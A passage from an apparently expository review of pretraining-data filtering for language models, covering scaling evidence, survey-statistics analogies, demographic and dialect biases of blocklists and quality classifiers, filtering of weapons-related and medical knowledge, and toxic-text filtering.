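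The agreement between the two trends is less reassuring than it looks, because they describe very different models at the same computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At 10³⁰ operations, 600 tokens per parameter would mean a model with about 17 trillion parameters making some 40 passes over the data, while four passes would mean about 170 trillion parameters. Both trends are also extended to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments, and some of the crossover points behind them are themselves extrapolated from shorter runs. The experiments are good evidence that strict filtering stops being worthwhile once computing power is abundant relative to text, but much weaker evidence about when that will happen.

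The result could also fail if the unfiltered web contained many false statements that look like reliable text. Mohri and colleagues found few in a check based on exam questions, but most of the pages they examined neither supported nor refuted the right answer. The check covered only four academic subjects, not online arguments about politics or medicine, and the researchers accept that models may learn some errors from the full pool.

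Mohri and colleagues list other limits too. Their models were all of one standard design and had no post-training. They kept or deleted text but did not reweight it, so the study does not test upsampling. Their small samples had fewer duplicates than the full crawl, and because the text dated from before 2023, AI had written little of it. They still expect filtering to matter wherever computing power is the bottleneck, which at present is everywhere.

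### Looser filters for larger models

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that ranks web pages by their similarity to questions from standard tests. The researchers trained more than 500 models, with computing budgets from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. Models trained on the filtered pages reached a given score with 4.7 times less computing power than models trained on the unfiltered pool. But the best share of the pool to keep grew with the budget, from 3 percent at 10²⁰ operations to a projected 30 percent at 10²³, which is beyond the largest budget they used.

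The pool had already been filtered. One version was a RefinedWeb corpus of 24 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the 240-trillion-token crawl that Mohri and colleagues sampled. Keeping 30 percent of that corpus would mean deleting about 97 percent of the original crawl.

Mohri and colleagues found that not filtering worked best at budgets where this study favoured a very strict filter, partly because the amount of available text differed. With 10²⁰ operations, a billion-parameter model can train on about 17 billion tokens. The best 3 percent of a 24-trillion-token pool is 720 billion tokens, far more than the model can use. With a sample of 670 million tokens, the same model runs out of new text almost at once. Scarcity isn't the whole explanation, because the best share of text to keep rose with the budget even without repeated passes, which suggests that larger models benefit from variety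 that smaller ones cannot absorb.

### The cost within a filtered subject

Neither study tested a value-motivated filter. Mohri and colleagues deleted pages for their language, repetitiveness or quality, and the other researchers selected pages that resembled exam questions. Both groups also judged models by average performance, which can hide a large loss in a small subject.

Filtering can reduce precision much more for some subjects than for others. If a filter deletes 2 percent of a corpus, D in Kish's formula is 1/0.98, or 1.02, and estimates about the rest of the corpus lose almost no precision. But if the deleted text includes nine tenths of the text on some subject, that subject has a tenth of its former sample, and random errors in estimates about it roughly triple.

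In the example of the fiction website, the developer deleted 180 of the 200 stories in which neighbours physically fight. Suppose half of all such fights end in an arrest. Cutting the sample from 200 stories to 20 raises the standard error of an estimate of that share from 3.5 percentage points to 11. Showing the surviving stories ten times each restores violence to its old share of the corpus, and a network may learn more from the first few repetitions. But the effective sample size is still 20, and if 14 of those 20 fights happen to end in an arrest, repetition trains the model towards a share of 70% instead of the correct 50%.

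## Coverage loss and whose text is removed

If a filter leaves 20 of the 200 stories about fights, the developer can restore the group's original weight by showing each remaining story ten times. Deleting all 200 is coverage loss, which no later weighting can undo because there are no stories left to repeat.

In the conditional formula, coverage loss can take two forms. If a developer deletes every document in which token t follows context c, but keeps other documents containing c, then E[w | c, t] is zero, and so is the probability of t after c, whatever weights the remaining documents receive. If the developer deletes every document containing c, E[w | c] is also zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The corpus then has no frequencies for that context, and a model has to extrapolate from similar ones. A developer who removes weapons text wants this result, but one who removes insults may cause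 it by accident for contexts other than insults.

### The size of the bias

Let u be the share of the population that the sampling frame leaves out. The population average is (1 − u) × covered average + u × excluded average. Subtracting this from the covered average gives the bias of a perfect survey of everyone in the frame:

bias = u × (covered average − excluded average).

When the bus company uses a list of village addresses, it leaves out the two farmers, so u is 0.2. Half the villagers ride the bus and neither farmer does, so the bias is 0.2 × (50 − 0), or 10 percentage points. This is the gap between the survey's 50 percent and the true 40 percent.

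The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* gives a coverage rate of 76.2 percent for people in group quarters, such as student halls and prisons, in the 2006 American Community Survey. If the missing 23.8 percent differed from the rest by 10 points on some question, the estimate for group quarters would be off by 2.4 points. The bureau adjusts some basic estimates to match official population totals, but this corrects the number of people without supplying the missing people's answers.

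The formula also shows why a developer can overlook coverage loss. Deleting a thousandth of a corpus can shift an average over the whole corpus by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But a village survey that leaves out the farmers can't be used to estimate anything about the farmers alone. Coverage loss can also bias estimates of relationships between variables, as *Coverage bias in variances, associations, and total error* (2010) points out for US telephone surveys that left out people with only a mobile phone. This matters for a language model because it learns little except the relationships between contexts and the words that follow them.

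### Deleting every page with a listed word

The blocklist used to filter C4, an English corpus from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting "bad" words. It includes "sex", so every page with that word gets a weight of zero, whether it is pornography, health advice or an article on death rates by age and sex.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 7.6 percent of the documents (about 30 million of 395 million) but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long as the others on average, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others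 dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

The researchers also used a classifier to label each page by variety of English. It was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, matched to US census figures on race and ethnicity. The list removed 42 percent of the pages labelled African American English, 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned and 6.2 percent of those labelled White-aligned.

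White-aligned pages made up 97.8 percent of C4, so the overall retention rate, Z, is close to their rate of 93.8 percent. The list therefore multiplied the share of African American English by w/Z, which is 0.58/0.938, or 0.62, a fall of 38 percent. The final share was 0.07 percent of C4, so it would have been about 0.11 percent without the list. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same classifier and found a slightly smaller fall, from 447,032 documents to 280,604.

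This is a low weight, not coverage loss, so showing the surviving pages about 1.6 times each would restore the group's old share. But it would not restore the mix of language within the group. Before the filter, the dialect feature that Deas and colleagues detected most often was the missing "is" in sentences such as "he running". After the filter, it was much less common than before, and other features had overtaken it. The filter therefore changed the word probabilities a model would learn for the dialect, as well as how often the dialect appears in training.

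The 42 percent figure depends heavily on the classifier. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American Language, their name for the dialect, read 1,054 of the texts it selected. The readers found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The removal rate is therefore reliable for text that this classifier identifies as the dialect, but the rate for text the dialect's speakers actually write could be higher or lower.

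### How a content filter selects authors

A filter against abuse deletes some abusive pages and, by mistake, some harmless ones. If a is the share of a group's pages that are abusive, the share it removes is

a × (share of abusive pages caught) + (1 − a) × (share of harmless pages deleted).

Suppose that 2 percent of pages in each of two dialects are abusive, and that a filter removes 90 percent of them. If it also removes 4.5 percent of the harmless pages in the first dialect and 41 percent in the second, it removes 6.2 percent of all pages in the first and 42 percent in the second, the same rates as C4's list. The filter then mostly selects pages by who wrote them, although its developer was thinking only about abuse.

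The same rates could also arise if the filter made equally few mistakes in both dialects. If 44 percent of the pages in one dialect were abusive, the filter would again remove 42 percent of that dialect. Someone has to read the deleted pages to tell these explanations apart. The C4 researchers did so for pages that mention sexual orientation. In a random sample of 50, they judged 22 percent of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Those are large error rates for a filter, though most of the pages were what the list was meant to catch.

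Word lists are crude, and many newer filters use classifiers. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia. Thirteen gave the African American Language texts lower average scores. These averages show which texts each filter favours, but not how much it would delete at a given threshold. The mainstream texts were about 50 percent longer on average, and longer pages tend to score higher, so length may explain part of the gap.

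Strict filtering can make a dialect so rare that reweighting is no longer practical. Texts that the classifier assigned to African American Language made up about 0.18 percent of RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu. To match RedPajama-v2's share, a developer would have to repeat each of the 15,907 such documents in FineWeb-Edu about 200 times. The Olmo 3 team found that the useful limit was about seven.

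Authors differ in more than dialect. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the occupations and places that authors mentioned there, and took one other page from each site. They then applied ten filters to those other pages. For filters that give scores, they calculated whose pages would be removed if a developer deleted roughly the lowest-scoring tenth, and whose would be kept if only the highest-scoring tenth remained. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, about 10 percent of each occupation's pages would be removed in the first case and about 10 percent kept in the second.

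| Text the classifier learned to prefer | Often deleted with the lowest tenth | Often kept in the highest tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (similar to GPT-3's filter) | Home inspectors, 33% | Correspondents, 38% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors, 31% | Game developers, 43% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Quilters, 25% | Correspondents, 32% |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planners, 21% | Sopranos, 33% |

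These filters favour some topics over others, and people write about their work, so the filters also favour some occupations. A game developer's page gained even more if it used many words typical of that job, whereas such words either made no difference to a home inspector's page or lowered its score. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. However, the filters did not always favour the powerful. Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages on every filter, and a country's economic output had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

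Language filters had a stronger effect on which regions' pages were kept. CLD2, which was used to select English pages for the Pile corpus, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as a page from a site in Northern Europe. Asian sites scored lowest on all four language filters even after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length. Some of the pages were partly in another language, but others were in English and full of product, personal or place names that the filters did not recognise as English.

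### Filtering each domain by its own rules

Standard quality rules would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the technical text Reflection AI chose, which is the same kind of error. The company corrected it because it wanted those pages. At the middle of that range, technical pages would have fallen from about 16 percent of Beam's distinct training text to about 3 percent.

Reflection AI avoided this by sorting pages before filtering them. Three small classifiers picked out mathematics first, then code, then other science, and a language classifier divided the rest into English and non-English. Each domain got its own filtering rules. To find them, the developers had a language model rate a sample of pages, and a program listed simple rules that would delete the lowest-rated pages. The developers looked at what each promising rule would delete and keep, chose one, and repeated the search on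 the remaining pages until further rules brought too little improvement. The final rules removed 15 percent of the science text, 45 percent of the mathematics and 68 percent of the general English text.

The 80 to 88 percent figure describes pages that had already passed Reflection AI's own filters, so it doesn't account for good pages that those filters deleted. To check its quality classifier for some of these mistakes, the company built a small set of easily misjudged pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects, and measured how often a classifier scored a good page above a bad one. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did so 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while Reflection AI's did so 91 percent of the time.

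A developer could treat a dialect in the same way, by identifying it and setting a separate threshold. But this requires an accurate classifier, and the one that most audits use for African American Language is wrong more often than right. The developer must also have noticed the problem. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training corpora and found few attempts to limit the effect of filters on minorities. As one exception, the team behind the Dolma corpus tested its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Most recent developers published neither their filtering code nor its results.

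### Men and women in filtered text

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters. They drew five samples of about 103,000 pages each from an August 2024 crawl and looked up the people named in them in Wikidata, a public database, to find their gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people listed in Wikidata, 21.5 percent of them women. The table shows four of the filters. The final column is calculated from the published removal rates.

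| Filter | Western men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial men removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

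All five filters against harmful text removed mentions of women at the highest rate, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a systematic bias. But in this test, none of these filters lowered women's share of mentions by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The quality filters raised that share by a larger amount, so a developer who used one filter of each kind would probably end up with a higher share of women than in the crawl. The test may understate the effect of C4's list, because it deleted single sentences, while the makers of C4 deleted whole pages.

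An overall share can hide whose mentions are removed. The harm filters removed mentions of men whose occupations were similar to those of men in the samples overall. Among Western women, the most common occupation in the removed text was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Some of this difference is the intended effect of a filter for sexual content.

A follow-up study reports much larger gaps, but only among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found that C4's list flagged 76.8 percent of such sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates do not show how much text the list would delete from the web, because they also depend on what the other filters flag. Suppose the list flags 2 percent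 of all sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag a further 2 percent about the first group and 1 percent about the second. The list then accounts for 50 percent of the flagged sentences about the first group and 67 percent about the second, although it flags both groups at the same rate. The list may well delete more text about transgender people, but establishing that would require counting the unflagged sentences too.

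### Whether a larger share is better representation

Some of the text about a group that a filter removes is abusive toward that group. A corpus with more pages about lesbians might just contain more pornography made for men, and many people would rather have a smaller share of the training text than be represented that way.

The native speakers who read C4 texts for Deas and colleagues provide some support for this view. They thought 51 percent of the texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. The readers judged 28.9 percent inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5 percent to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 that was not filtered with the word list, so the list had removed some of what it was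 meant to remove. These two rates are uncertain, though, because the readers barely agreed on what was appropriate and agreed no better than chance on what was a stereotype.

Stranisci and colleagues report opposing evidence. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from their study and would have kept 88.5 percent of the ones that filters had flagged. But the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so to estimate the percentage for flagged text in general, they would have needed inverse-probability weights like those Reflection AI used to test its detector for faulty scans. The students' reasons also conflicted. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, and to keep 22 because removal would make sex workers less visible. Both groups included advertisements for sexual services.

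Text about a group and text by its members are different populations. Abuse of a group is mostly written by outsiders, so a filter could remove it without removing members' own writing. Some members may not want their writing included. Lucy and colleagues note that some authors would prefer developers not to train on their work at all. Others may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English.

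A group's share of the corpus is therefore a poor measure of how well the corpus represents it. Deleting harmless pages from one group at several times the rate for another is still unjustified, since removing a woman's account of her marriage to another woman does nothing to reduce abuse. Separate removal rates for abusive and harmless text about each group, measured on a representative sample of pages, would be useful, but none of these audits provides them.

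### Effects on the corpus and on the model

None of these audits trained a model to see what the removals did. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* predicts that models trained on a corpus filtered this way will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but does not test this. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect on models to future work, and Lucy and colleagues and Deas and colleagues also examined only the text. Reflection AI did train models to compare quality classifiers for general English text, but its figure of 80 to 88 percent comes from counting tokens, not from testing those models.

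The effect on a model should vary greatly between these cases. If C4's list had deleted 42 percent of a dialect at random, random errors in estimates about that dialect would have grown by about 31 percent, and the effect on a large model might be hardly noticeable. If only 16,000 documents in the dialect were left in a corpus the size of FineWeb-Edu, the model would have to learn about the dialect mostly from quotations, song titles and other people's descriptions. Researchers could test either prediction by training one model with the deleted text and one without it, as they have done for toxic text.

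## Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose

Several research groups have trained such pairs of models to test the effect of deleting text about weapons, viruses or medicine. This kind of filter is meant to cause coverage loss. It succeeds if the model cannot work out the missing material from the remaining text but still learns neighbouring subjects.

### Two filters for weapons-related text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological weapons. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The questions cover background someone would need before making such a weapon, such as virology and laboratory methods.

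The filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as relevant to biological threats. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which estimated the probability that it was hazardous. More than 90 percent of documents had fewer than two terms and skipped the classifier, so filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model.

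In some versions, the team skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list caught. This removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of midtraining documents. Adding the classifier at midtraining reduced the share of midtraining documents removed to 4.96 percent.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25 percent on the hazard questions. For the "options hidden" column, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

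| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

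With the options hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. With the options shown, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at spotting plausible answers. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models could pick the right answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain in the rest.

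In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect from Anthropic's filter for weapons text. Accuracy on hazard questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. No score on tests of harmless abilities fell significantly at that setting. Overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

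Chen and colleagues first compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test, and a large prompted model did best. But when they used it as a second check on the real corpus, the score on hazard questions of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which in survey terms means they validated the classifier on a sample from the wrong population.

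Other developers reveal less. OpenAI states in the model card for an open-weights model, quoted in Fortune (2025), that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". EleutherAI led the 6.9-billion-parameter study, and according to its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, no developer that reported such filtering had published a precise measure of how it changed the model.

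### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of one paragraph is like throwing away an entire survey interview because of one bad answer. Statisticians would normally discard only the answer. Rathi and Radford (2026) did the same with text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their classifier marks individual tokens, which get a weight of zero in training while the rest of the document keeps a weight of one. The model can then learn about a war from a news story without being trained on its two sentences about a disease outbreak.

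The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and tried two kinds of token filter. One leaves medical tokens visible as context but does not train the model to predict them. The other also hides them from the model by replacing them with a blank marker.

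To compare token and document filters fairly, Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both, deleting between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When both filters worsened the prediction of medical text by the same amount, token filtering worsened the prediction of biology papers less than document filtering did.

They also calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about a 7,000th of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with blanked tokens. For document filtering, the figure was about a 30th. The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little the filtered corpus teaches about medicine. Teaching a filtered model medicine from medical text would take far less computing power than teaching it from the filtered corpus.

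On two medical entrance and licensing exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. One free-form answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but did not noticeably change scores in other sciences or the humanities.

The kind of filter also affected post-training. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with blanked tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on data with whole documents deleted refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. A filter can therefore leave general knowledge intact but make it harder to train a model to refuse only the intended questions.

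### Precision, recall and the threshold

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter deletes, and precision is the share of deleted documents that are hazardous. Lowering the threshold for deletion raises recall and usually lowers precision.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of a corpus's 100,000 documents are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues' word list had a recall of 98 percent on labelled documents and deleted 8.42 percent of their pretraining corpus. Another version of their filter, with a much less sensitive classifier, deleted only 0.94 percent. Suppose 800 of the documents this version would delete from the example corpus are hazardous.

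| Filter | Deleted | Hazardous deleted | Harmless deleted | Hazardous left | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list alone | 8,420 | 980 | 7,440 | 20 | 12% | 98% |
| Word list and less sensitive classifier | 940 | 800 | 140 | 200 | 85% | 80% |

Using the word list alone catches 180 more hazardous documents but also removes 7,300 more harmless ones, or about 41 for each extra hazard. The word list's measured precision was much higher, at 44 or 58 percent depending on the test set, but more than a third of the documents in those sets were hazardous. Where hazards are rarer, the same filter mistakenly deletes more harmless documents for each hazardous one it catches, so precision on an enriched test set is a poor guide to precision on the corpus.

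A threshold also implies a judgement about costs. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, deleting a passage with probability p of being hazardous is worthwhile when

p × cost of keeping a hazard > (1 − p) × cost of losing a harmless passage.

In their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105. This threshold is right if keeping one hazardous passage is as bad as losing 0.9895/0.0105, or about 94, harmless ones. They say they preferred deleting too much to missing hazards, but they do not use this ratio to justify the threshold.

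Even with the classifier, the filter made some odd mistakes. It deleted a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. General test scores hardly changed, so EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

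General scores are weak evidence that a model can keep its knowledge of neighbouring subjects after filtering. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to the deleted text. If all subjects counted equally, a 10-point fall in those four would lower the average by 0.7 points. The separate biology tests by Chen and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford are better evidence.

The hazardous documents that a filter misses have an effect out of proportion to their number. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by AE Studio and Anthropic, tested filtering of specialist subjects such as virology and nuclear physics when only half of the documents had labels. The filter kept all unlabelled documents. The resulting model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training.

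An incomplete filter achieves so little because it only shrinks the sample of a subject, and a network can learn something from even small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

They also found that a poor classifier can still be useful if it deletes nearly all medical text and most, but not all, of the neighbouring text, because a large enough model can learn the neighbouring subjects from what remains. In survey terms, the filter removes coverage of medical text but only reduces precision for the neighbouring text. The very strict filters lowered performance on everything, so this method needs a larger model to make up the loss.

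### Estimating missing text from its neighbours

Statisticians call a subgroup of a population, such as the farm residents, a stratum, and they can sometimes estimate a missing stratum from neighbouring ones. Suppose three of the four villagers near the bus stop ride every week, but only one of the four at the edge of the village does. A company with no farmers in its sample could extend the trend and guess that few farmers ride. This guess would be right for the parish, but no amount of data from the village could confirm it.

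How well a model can make such a guess depends on how much the missing text has in common with the rest. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out certain topics. On stories about deadlines, one of the omitted topics, it did as well as an unfiltered model 65 percent of the way through training. Most of what a model needs to predict a children's story is the same whatever the topic. Medical papers contain far more that appears nowhere else, so the filtered models in Rathi and Radford's study did much worse on them.

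The clearest measurement comes from protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of a protein's sequence. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared each model's ranking of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements.

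Increasing the size of the unfiltered model raised the rank correlation for viral proteins by 0.196. The filtered model gained 0.071, or 36 percent as much (confidence interval 13 to 60 percent). For other proteins, the filtered model gained 99 percent as much as the unfiltered one. The filtered models therefore learned something about viral proteins from non-viral ones, but much less than they would have from the viral proteins themselves.

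Maiwald and colleagues also compared narrow and broad filters. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11 percent of the data) raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent of the data) raised it by 0.161. The broad filter was 42 times as large but had only 1.6 times the effect. When they removed some families of viruses and kept others, performance suffered mostly on the removed families. A narrow filter can work well if the developer knows exactly which material to remove.

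So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown with model size, although larger models might be expected to guess missing material better. This pattern appears in proteins, in medical text and in experiments by Roland and colleagues with models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve mainly by learning general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific material, which filtering removes.

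A model might also deduce a missing fact by combining harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites studies in which language models drew surprisingly general conclusions from separate pieces of training data, and lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise this way from text that passes a realistic filter. The filtering experiments do not answer that question, since none tested a model that reasons at length before answering. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from the few hazardous examples that a filter misses.

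O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent good guesses by having a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong details, then adding the results to midtraining. Combining this with filtering was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the hazard questions. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

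### Filling the gap after pretraining

A user can give a filtered model the missing information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers related to biological threats. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use them.

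A model with web search can therefore recover much of what a filter removed, if the material is online and easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could then find it without the model. Filtering is more useful when the information is scattered or hard to obtain.

Further training can also supply the missing knowledge. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one on hazardous knowledge after extended training on the kind of text the filter had removed. Training on unrelated text did not raise their scores, although it quickly undid a rival method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining. Other studies found filtering easier to undo. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the lost performance on viral proteins with modest resources, and *DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered language model caught up on medical text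 after very little further training. The studies cover different subjects and measure recovery differently, so their results are hard to compare directly.

Documents in a prompt and further training both bring in text from outside the filtered corpus, much as a bus company that left farmers out of its survey could go back and interview a few. Filtering therefore protects only as long as the missing text is hard to get, so Maiwald and colleagues also recommend controlling access to the data or the models.

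### Doctors, defenders and restricted access

The strongest objection to this kind of filter is that preventing harm takes the same knowledge as causing it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the examples of virology, which can help someone make a vaccine or a deadly pathogen, and cybersecurity, which can help someone repair a weakness or exploit it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keywords and other coarse methods cannot separate them. If so, no threshold would give both high precision and high recall.

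*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping the hazardous sentences and putting a special marker before each one. The model keeps the knowledge, and developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests. But Chen and colleagues object to this general approach because a user who gets past the refusals could still obtain the information.

The usual reply to the objection is to give the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could avoid training two models from scratch by teaching the deleted material to a copy of the filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement, in which everyone uses the same filtered model but only trusted users can connect it to a database of sensitive documents. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using documents it is given, and this weakness becomes an advantage here as long as the developer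 controls access to the model.

Roland and colleagues added a small, removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. During training, text on that subject always updates its module and only sometimes updates the rest of the network, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then switch the module off for the public and on for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of active modules.

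Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering when all the documents had labels, and much better when half the labels were missing. In the second case, the model with the module off predicted the unwanted subjects only as well as an unfiltered model 60 percent of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85 percent of the way through. The researchers suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is not sure whether it will.

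Restricted access answers the objection well for a biosecurity laboratory that a developer can identify and vet. It works less well for a rural doctor with an unusual case, or for the many programmers who maintain small software projects, because no developer could vet them all. It does nothing for people who depend on open-weight models, since releasing an unfiltered version to some of them would soon make it available to everyone. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for details of weapons production, which few people legitimately need. It is much weaker for medicine, even though some of the best evidence that filtering works comes from medicine.

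## Toxic text: deleting it, keeping it or labelling it

Developers filter out text about weapons to keep a model from learning about them. With insults, slurs and threats, they want a model that can recognise abuse, for example to help moderate a forum, but doesn't write it. Deleting toxic text could weaken the model's ability both to recognise abuse and to write it, so researchers have also tried keeping the text and either suppressing its effects later or labelling it.

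### Deleting toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two corpora, the Pile and a copy of C4 made without the word list. They scored pages for toxicity with the Perspective API, which rates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text profane, insulting or threatening. They then deleted every page that scored above a threshold, which they varied. In separate runs they deleted pages that scored badly on a quality classifier, which favours text resembling Wikipedia and books.

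They then measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text. To measure how well each model recognised toxic text, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples of offensive language and tested it on new ones. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| What the filter deleted | Data kept | Toxic generation | Recognition of toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% |
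| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |
| Pages with a word on C4's list | 79% | −26% | −1.8% |
| The least toxic pages | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |
| The lowest-quality pages | 91% | +7% | −0.1% |
| All but the higher-quality pages | 46% | +10% | +1.8% |

Toxicity filters reduce toxic generation more than they reduce the model's ability to recognise toxic text. The 0.5 threshold cut toxic generation by a third and recognition by less than 2 percent. C4's word list reduced recognition as much but toxic generation less. The strictest filter reduced recognition mainly on hard cases. Accuracy fell from 91.1 to 90.2 percent on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, and from 84.2 to 75.6 percent on the hardest examples from DynaHate, a test built to fool classifiers.

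The strictest toxicity filter also lowered scores on unrelated question answering by 2.7 percent. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less training text may be part of the reason. It can't be the only reason, because the quality filter that kept only 46 percent of the data raised those scores slightly.

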